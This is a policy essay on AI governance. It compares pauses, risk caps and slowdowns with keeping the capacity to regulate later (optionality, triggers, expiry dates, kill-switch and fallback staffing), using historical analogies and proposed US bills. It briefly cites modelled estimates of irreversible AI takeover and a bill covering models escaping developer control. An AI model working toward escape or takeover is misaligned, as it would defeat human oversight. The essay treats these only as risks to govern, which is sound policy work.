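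Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. AI companies might move their work to less careful countries or into military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that progress leaps ahead when the pause ends. A temporary ban might become permanent if officials keep finding reasons to delay the launch. He worries less about a pause in which the leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. He gives no probabilities for these outcomes.

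### Limiting both risk and delay

Some proposals try to limit the danger of moving too fast and the cost of moving too slowly at the same time. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040 through a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look*. A month later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out what the US government could do alone. It offers four options:

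- a temporary pause, during which companies could use their computing power only to serve customers;
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research;
- a rule that only models at least nine months old may help with AI research;
- a cap on the existential risk that each company may create, such as 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors.

The group's example covers the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. A risk cap could lower that chance to about 40%. Chinese companies are four to eight months behind, but they learn a lot from American models. The group therefore estimates that they would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, so the US could delay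 for roughly that long before losing its lead.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise to limit both monthly risk and delay. The answer depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. A short delay is enough to meet a strict risk limit if research is productive, but meeting the same limit could take years if it is not.

In Gan's scenario, the most powerful model would be about 57 times too dangerous without any safety research, so researchers must halve the danger nearly six times. If a company put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. Development can take up to 30 months, the usual 18 plus a year of delay. But if research were half as productive, the halvings would take more than 34 months, and the company couldn't keep both promises under any policy.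 Both promises can hold only if productivity is at least 57% of the scenario's value.

Gan then constructs a policy that works if productivity is at least 69% of that value. For the first year the company does only safety research. It then develops its models exactly as it would have done, but a year later. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so development needs an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. At 69% productivity, this leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed in the original scenario.

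In return for the promise, customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The loss comes early because they receive nothing for the first 30 months. Better evidence would make the loss much smaller. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the scenario's value, customers would lose 4.1% of services under a policy with seven and a half months of initial safety research, which would also leave a risk of about 8%.

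These results follow from the AI Futures Project's judgments. Neither the 75% nor the productivity of safety research was measured. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the danger are between 5% and 10%. The model also assumes that companies obey the rules, and it does not adjust the value of services for the chance that people survive to use them.

Slowing down can also increase the danger, because companies would spend longer operating dangerous models. If safety research achieved nothing, the minimum shares would raise the risk of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, and a rule restricting AI research to older models would raise it by about 17 points.

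Gan's results support delaying the pause less strongly than Bostrom's do. With constant research productivity, a 12-month pause devoted partly to safety works best at the start, lowering the risk from 75% to 15%. A later start is clearly better only if stronger models make research more productive and early findings lose much of their value. When Gan assumes both, starting in the tenth month is best, but it only lowers the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

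### What past caution cost

Nuclear power is a common example of caution that did more harm than good. From the late 1960s, construction costs stopped falling and began to rise, partly because regulators demanded more safety features. In *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates* (2017), Peter Lang calculated that if the earlier trends had continued until 2015, nuclear power could have replaced enough coal and gas to prevent up to 9.5 million deaths.

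That figure assumes that costs could have kept falling for more than 40 years. Regulation was only one reason they did not. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, caused more than half of the increase in US costs between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules explained only part of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings.

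Estimates for Germany are more reliable because they concern plants that were already running. Germany closed more than half of its nuclear capacity after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and coal plants replaced much of the lost output. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimate the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. They conclude that avoiding nuclear accidents and waste would justify this cost only if the risk were much higher than the evidence suggests.

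Golden Rice is genetically modified to supply vitamin A, and children who lack the vitamin can go blind or die. In *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) used an option model to study why India had not approved the rice. They calculated that waiting made sense only if the government believed approval had costs of at least $199 million a year, and that a decade of delay had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life.

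Critics such as the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone reply that the rice was not ready. The version announced in 2000 contained little of the nutrient, and a much richer one followed only in 2005. In later field trials, the rice yielded less than the varieties farmers already grew. Part of the delay would therefore have happened whatever the rules were. The Philippines approved the crop for cultivation in 2021, but a court revoked the permits in 2024.

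The American swine flu campaign of 1976 is a closer example of acting before the capacity to act declines, because vaccination comes too late for many people once a pandemic has spread. When a new strain killed a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey, the government decided to vaccinate the whole population. It vaccinated more than 40 million people in about ten weeks, but the pandemic never came. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, per 100,000 people vaccinated, and officials stopped the campaign.

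In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Neustadt and Fineberg criticized the government for deciding more than it had to, when it could have produced the vaccine at once and waited for signs of spread before using it. David Sencer, who had led the campaign, and J. Donald Millar later defended the decision, arguing that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake.

Evidence on whether false alarms weaken later responses is mixed. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes kill more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. But when Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the American Southeast for *Cry Wolf Effect?*, the local false-alarm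 rate did not predict whether people took shelter. A false tornado warning only sends people to a basement for a short time, so these studies may be of little use in judging the effect of a needless year-long halt to an industry.

### Going to war before power declines

Preventive war is the best-studied case of acting because one's power is about to decline. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, Levy (1987) describes the motive as preferring to fight now rather than risk fighting later in worse conditions. A state can have this motive even when nothing suggests that its rival is about to attack.

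War destroys things that both sides could have kept, so Fearon (1995) asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why they do not make a deal instead. His answer for preventive war is that the rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will force it to keep that promise once it is strong. Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that bargaining fails when the shift in power is large and fast.

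Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 in each of two periods. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning a war now but only a 30% chance later. Fighting reduces its payoff by 10, and the winner keeps the territory. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10, or 130, to the declining state. To keep the peace, the rival could hand over the whole territory for the first period, worth 100. In the second period, however, the rival would only have to offer what the declining state could then gain by fighting, which is 0.3 × 100 − 10, or 20. Peace is worth at most 120, so the declining state attacks. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 50%, peace could be worth up to 140, and the two states could make a deal.

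The logic is sound, but leaders have often applied it to bad forecasts. In 1914, German generals expected Russia to complete a large rearmament by about 1917 and preferred to fight before then. Historians disagree about how much this fear contributed to the war. Germany lost the war, and Russia collapsed into revolution in 1917. The political scientist Jack Snyder notes that all the continental great powers thought 1914 a better year to fight than a later one, though they could not all have been right.

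In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq partly to stop it from building weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors later found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. About 4,500 American soldiers and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the war and the violence that followed. In terms of the q model, the governments overestimated p, the chance that the threat was real, and greatly underestimated c, the cost of acting.

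Losing an advantage has sometimes turned out to be tolerable. In the early 1950s, several American officials and commanders argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it had a large nuclear arsenal. Presidents Truman and Eisenhower refused, the Soviet Union caught up, and the two countries never fought a nuclear war. This outcome shows that people who expect to lose power may overlook other ways of protecting themselves, such as deterrence and treaties. It does not prove that waiting was safe, because the two countries came close to nuclear war more than once.

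Fearon's commitment problem also applies to AI. Companies that profit from automation might sincerely promise to support displaced workers, but have little reason to keep that promise once workers have lost their influence. This is a reason to make such promises binding early. Powell's result is also a reason to slow the shift in power, because a slower shift makes a bargain easier to reach and gives people less reason to take drastic action.

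### Which costs apply to slow disempowerment?

Some measures against gradual disempowerment would delay the benefits of AI less than a halt to AI development would. A rule that human inspectors must decide serious cases hardly delays a cure for cancer, so Bostrom's argument about lost lives applies only weakly to it. Economy-wide measures are more like a halt. Bostrom notes that taxes on data centres and laws against layoffs would slow AI progress somewhat, even if governments adopted them for other reasons.

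Losing ground to rivals is also a smaller problem for an inspectorate. The Netherlands could keep its food inspectors without helping any foreign AI company catch up. The problem grows if the restrictions cover whole industries or the armed forces, where Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that hold back to be at a competitive disadvantage.

Badly aimed rules that stay in force are probably the main danger. Gan's policy ends after 30 months, but a rule that protects human roles has no natural end date. If services were equally valuable every year and the discount rate were 3%, losing 13% of services for five years would be about as bad as losing 1.8% every year forever. A modest permanent rule can therefore do as much harm as a severe temporary one, and it may get less attention because the yearly loss is small.

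If a halt to AI development ended without any sign of danger, everyone would notice the false alarm, and Bostrom fears that people would then refuse a second halt when they needed it. The AI Futures Project expects early restrictions to make later ones easier to impose, because they would set a precedent and give officials practice. It also warns that a government that plans to wait may change its mind or recognize the dangerous stage too late. Early action could plausibly provoke a backlash or provide useful practice, and a small restriction seems more likely than a halt to provide the practice without the backlash. A needless rule in one inspectorate would probably go unnoticed outside it, which limits the damage to public trust but also makes the rule harder to repeal.

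Some precautions avoid most of these drawbacks because, as Winter and Bullock argue, governments can build the capacity to regulate without imposing heavy rules yet. A halt would have large drawbacks and might not prevent gradual disempowerment, since ministries could keep replacing inspectors with software they already had. Under the AI Futures Project's simplest option for a halt, companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers, which could make existing AI cheaper and speed up the replacement.

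## Can the ability to act be kept without acting yet?

A minister who is not ready to restrict inspection software can still pay to keep a restriction possible. The ministry could let the software into every office but have some inspectors keep practicing without it, so that they could take over if the evidence in year five was unfavorable. In the q model, that spending raises q, the retention probability.

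### What a higher q is worth

In the model's main example, the threat has a 10% chance of being real and would cost 100, while the intervention costs 4. Acting now costs 4 and waiting costs 0.4 + 10(1 − q) on average, so a society that picks the cheaper course pays

min{4, 0.4 + 10(1 − q)}.

Raising q from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers this cost from 3.4 to 1.4, so it is worth 2.0. Raising q from 0.3 to 0.5 is worth nothing, because the society should act at once in both cases. Extra capacity has value only if it leaves q above 0.64, where waiting is better. A small programme can therefore be poor value. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.7 is worth 0.6, while raising it to 0.9 is worth 2.6.

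The value also depends on how likely the threat is.

| Chance that the threat is real | Value of raising q from 0.3 to 0.5 | Value of raising q from 0.7 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 0 | 1.2 |

If the threat has a 2% chance of being real, acting now never makes sense, but capacity is still worth something because the society would use it only after learning that the threat was real. Capacity can also help people agree on whether to wait when some put the threat at 5% and others at 20%. If q is 0.7, only those at 5% would wait, but if q is 0.9, both groups would. Both should be willing to pay 1.0 to raise q from 0.7 to 0.9.

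In the main example, capacity is worth at most 3.6, the expected saving from not intervening needlessly. This limit doesn't rise with the size of the loss, because a society that fears a huge loss can always act now at a cost of 4. But if it can't act now, perhaps because nobody knows what would work or no majority would vote for it, the limit no longer applies. Raising q by 0.2 is then worth 2 if the loss is 100 and 20 if the loss is 1,000.

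Testing the capacity to act also adds value. Suppose a training programme has an even chance of raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 and otherwise does nothing. If the society never learns whether the programme worked, q averages 0.7 and the programme is worth 0.6. If a drill reveals this while the society can still act early, the programme is worth 1.3.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock call their version of this strategy "radical optionality". Governments would avoid heavy regulation of AI for now and build up their ability to regulate it well later. The argument has four assumptions:

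- Within ten years, AI may bring about a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution.
- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, what its benefits and risks will be, or how best to govern it.
- A technology with such military importance will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Building the institutions for that oversight will take years.

The fourth assumption makes the strategy urgent. Winter and Bullock say it takes time to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and write flexible but lawful powers. They don't measure how long each step takes, but the hiring problem is plausible because private companies can pay many times a government salary.

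The proposed measures would give governments information, expertise and flexible legal authority. AI companies would send safety test results to a government office and publish the less sensitive parts. Under a rule that the Biden administration proposed but never finalized, about five companies would each have sent one email every few months. Auditors would check what companies reported, and the law would protect employees who disclosed serious dangers. Governments would hire more experts than they currently need and could keep a "reserve corps" of private-sector specialists to call on in an emergency.

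Winter and Bullock illustrate the case for flexible authority with SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind a leading system. Legislators would have had to pass a new law to change the threshold, whereas a regulator with the power to define it could have acted much faster.

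Winter and Bullock think governments should be willing to spend "an almost unlimited amount" of money and effort on such measures. In the q model, that follows only if governments can't act now, since otherwise the cost of early action limits what capacity is worth. Winter and Bullock do seem to believe governments can't act now. They argue that early rules for poorly understood technologies often fail, and that sweeping measures such as a ban on frontier AI development realistically can't become law soon. Someone who knows of a low-cost early measure that would work has less reason to spend money on keeping the option to act later.

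The strategy is also better suited to dangerous AI models than to gradual disempowerment. An agency that is excellent at testing whether a model could help design a weapon doesn't supply the food inspectors the minister needs. Applying the strategy to gradual disempowerment would mean keeping expertise in every institution that hands work to AI, which is a much larger and less glamorous job.

### Powers used too soon, or too late

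Some critics fear that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock take this concern seriously, but reply that most of the measures they propose only provide information and staff, and that elected politicians can oversee the agencies. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out broader emergency powers. As a warning, they cite a dispute in which the US government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the AI company Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation.

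The model gives a rough idea of how much this objection should count. Suppose new powers raise q from 0.7 to 0.9, a gain of 2.0, but also tempt the government to intervene when the threat is not real. If a needless intervention causes a loss of 4, the temptation cancels the gain only if the government gives in more than 56% of the time. If the powers invite a much heavier intervention that causes a loss of 20, that threshold falls to 11%. This supports Winter and Bullock's preference for information over emergency powers, although leaving those powers out also makes a fast response harder.

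Critics on the other side doubt that governments would use the capacity in time. One reader responding to Bullock's summary of the argument in AI Frontiers wrote that deciding when to exercise the option is the harder problem. If an agency has a 90% chance of being able to carry out a measure, but its political leaders have only a 60% chance of ordering it in time, q is 0.54, and the society should act now however good the agency is.

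Authorities that prepare for a bank failure may or may not use what they prepared. After the 2008 financial crisis, many governments gave regulators the power to sell or wind down a failing bank and made large banks plan for it. In March 2023 the Bank of England used such powers to sell the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank to HSBC over a weekend, for £1. Days later the Swiss government had a similar plan ready for Credit Suisse, but chose to support a takeover by UBS with emergency legislation instead. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, later described the unused plan as an alternative that could have been carried out.

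### Triggers agreed in advance

A government is less likely to hesitate if it decides beforehand what evidence will lead it to act. Winter and Bullock recommend "if-then commitments", rules that take effect only when a stated condition is met. Such a rule saves time when the evidence arrives and reassures companies that the government won't act without it.

American banking law has contained triggers of this kind since 1991, but they can come too late even when they work as written. Regulators must generally take over a bank within 90 days once its tangible capital falls to 2% of its assets. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2011 that these rules had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund, partly because a bank's capital usually falls only after its other problems have become serious. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalized when its customers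 withdrew $42 billion in one day.

A trigger can also be set for the wrong harm. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) describes a draft bill that would let the US government block a model that posed a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that the draft arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model and could prevent stronger rules. Anthropic then said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Even if such a threshold helped against catastrophes, it would do nothing about gradual disempowerment, which might never involve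 a single event of that size.

A trigger for the inspectorate would have to measure the capacity itself. Suppose the ministry needs 50 trained inspectors to take back all serious cases, loses ten a year, and needs three years to decide on replacements and train them. It should start recruiting when 80 inspectors are left. If it waits until there are only 50, it will have 20 when the first replacements are ready.

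The default also matters. If recruitment starts automatically at 80 unless parliament votes to stop it, opponents have to win that vote. If reaching 80 only permits the minister to recruit, recruitment might never start. Even an automatic trigger can fail if the ministry starts counting people as inspectors who have not inspected a factory for years.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date reduces the loss when acting early turns out to be a mistake. In the main example, suppose a rule that expires lets the society recover half the cost of a needless intervention. Acting now then costs 2.2 on average instead of 4. But a 10% chance that the legislature fails to renew the rule when the threat is real adds 1.0 to the expected cost, which is more than half of the saving, and an 18% chance cancels the saving entirely.

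Both kinds of failure happen. The US Congress attached expiry dates to several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then repeatedly renewed some of them until they lapsed in 2020. A federal programme for protecting chemical plants from terrorists expired in July 2023 because the Senate did not pass an extension that the House of Representatives had approved by 409 votes to 1. Inspectors lost their authority to inspect the plants, although few politicians thought the inspections unnecessary.

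An expiry date is therefore more useful on a restriction than on the capacity to impose one. The Great American AI Act, a draft that members of Congress circulated in June 2026, would have written into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section* lists $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, along with permission to pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. But the Cato Institute noted that all the provisions on CAISI would have expired after three years. An expert might hesitate to leave a secure job for an agency guaranteed for only that long. A date for reviewing the agency's powers would avoid this problem because it would not put the agency's existence in doubt.

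### Staff and fallback procedures

Keeping staff raises q directly, and the minister can estimate how much to spend on it. In the earlier example of a €60 million law, where bad software would cause €200 million of later harm, waiting was better only if the later law had more than an 80% chance of working. Raising that chance from 80% to 95% is worth €12 million. Keeping 20 inspectors in practice for five years, at €80,000 a year each, would cost €8 million, which is worthwhile if it raises the chance that much. Keeping 40 would cost €16 million, more than the increase is worth.

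The inspectors also have to keep the right skills. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots could mostly still control the plane and read the instruments, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position and recognizing instrument failures. Similarly, an inspector might remember how to take a sample but lose the habit of asking why a factory's records look too clean. Regular work on real cases without the software would probably protect that habit better than an annual refresher course, but it would give up some of the software's savings.

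Unused capacity is easy to neglect. The United States handed out about 85 million protective masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when Covid-19 arrived. South Korea did prepare after its own warning, a deadly outbreak of another coronavirus in 2015. It changed its law so that laboratories could use new tests in an emergency before full approval, and it used that power to authorize its first Covid-19 test in early February 2020.

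Some broader evidence suggests that preparation helps, though it is imperfect. The 2019 Global Health Security Index scores countries on their readiness for epidemics. In a 2023 analysis that adjusted for age and unreported deaths, Ledesma and colleagues found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths during the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States, which ranked first in the index, was an exception, and it recorded more Covid-19 deaths than any other country. Better-prepared countries also differ in other ways, so preparation may not explain the whole difference.

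A fallback procedure is a way to carry on without the AI system. In July 2026, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

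A government is unlikely to use such a switch if doing so would stop its own offices from working. In May 2021, a ransomware attack led Ireland's health service to shut down its computer systems. Hospitals went on treating patients with pen and paper, but they cancelled many appointments, and recovery took about four months. Staff could fall back on paper partly because many had used it before. If a ministry replaced its inspectors with software in 2027, it would have fewer people each year who had done inspections themselves, so it would need to practise the fallback while they were still there.

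### What current proposals would preserve

Three bills in the US Congress, none of which has become law, would create much of the capacity that Winter and Bullock want, but they also go further. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up evaluations of advanced AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain wants other countries to agree to a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027.

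| Proposal | Capacity it would build | What it would restrict | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations evaluate models | The government could block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Revised version of a July bill, now without a Republican sponsor |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations evaluate models | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Newly introduced in the Senate |
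| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside AI companies | Models must meet government standards, and the regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican sponsor |
| Manchester Compact | Disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks | Countries would commit to human oversight of AI | Aim for 2027, not an agreement |

The FRONTIER Act is the least restrictive. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced its first version on 23 July. That version grew out of the draft Great American AI Act, and *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that Congress took only seven weeks to turn that draft into a bill. This is some evidence that legislators can move quickly, but passing a bill into law takes far longer, and the revised bill has lost its formal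 Republican support.

The Targeted News Service carried Senator Adam Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act on 3 December. A licence is a strong trigger because a model can't go ahead until the regulator agrees, so delay favours caution. But an understaffed regulator would also hold up safe models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a different blueprint for federal rules, argues instead that such a requirement has force only if CAISI has the people and tools to keep up with every release. It adds that, with only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

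The SAFE AI Act would do that testing inside the government. It would also let CAISI require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development. Hashim and colleagues think this requirement could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The Act's sponsors promise civil penalties for violations and emergency powers against models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

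The emergency powers would apply almost at once, but most of the Act would take effect only after 18 months. If the capacity to act has an 11.25% chance of disappearing each year, as in the earlier example, the chance of losing it during those 18 months is about 16%. Some delay is unavoidable because evaluators have to be hired and trained, but Congress could fund that work before the rules apply.

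All three bills would let states keep stronger laws, which preserves a second source of capacity to act. The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for the most advanced models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) had called the earlier draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping override of state laws made it harmful on balance. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so if it removed the states' powers and its own framework proved inadequate, it might take years to correct the mistake.

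As described so far, these proposals mainly concern what AI companies build and release. Slower progress at those companies would give ministries more time, and human oversight under the Manchester Compact could in principle extend to public services. But none of the three American bills appears to require a government to keep people who can do the work it hands to AI. Cabinets can require this without waiting for Congress or the G20. The Dutch cabinet, for instance, could use the AI plans it has promised for early 2027 to state how many serious cases each inspectorate must be able to decide without AI.
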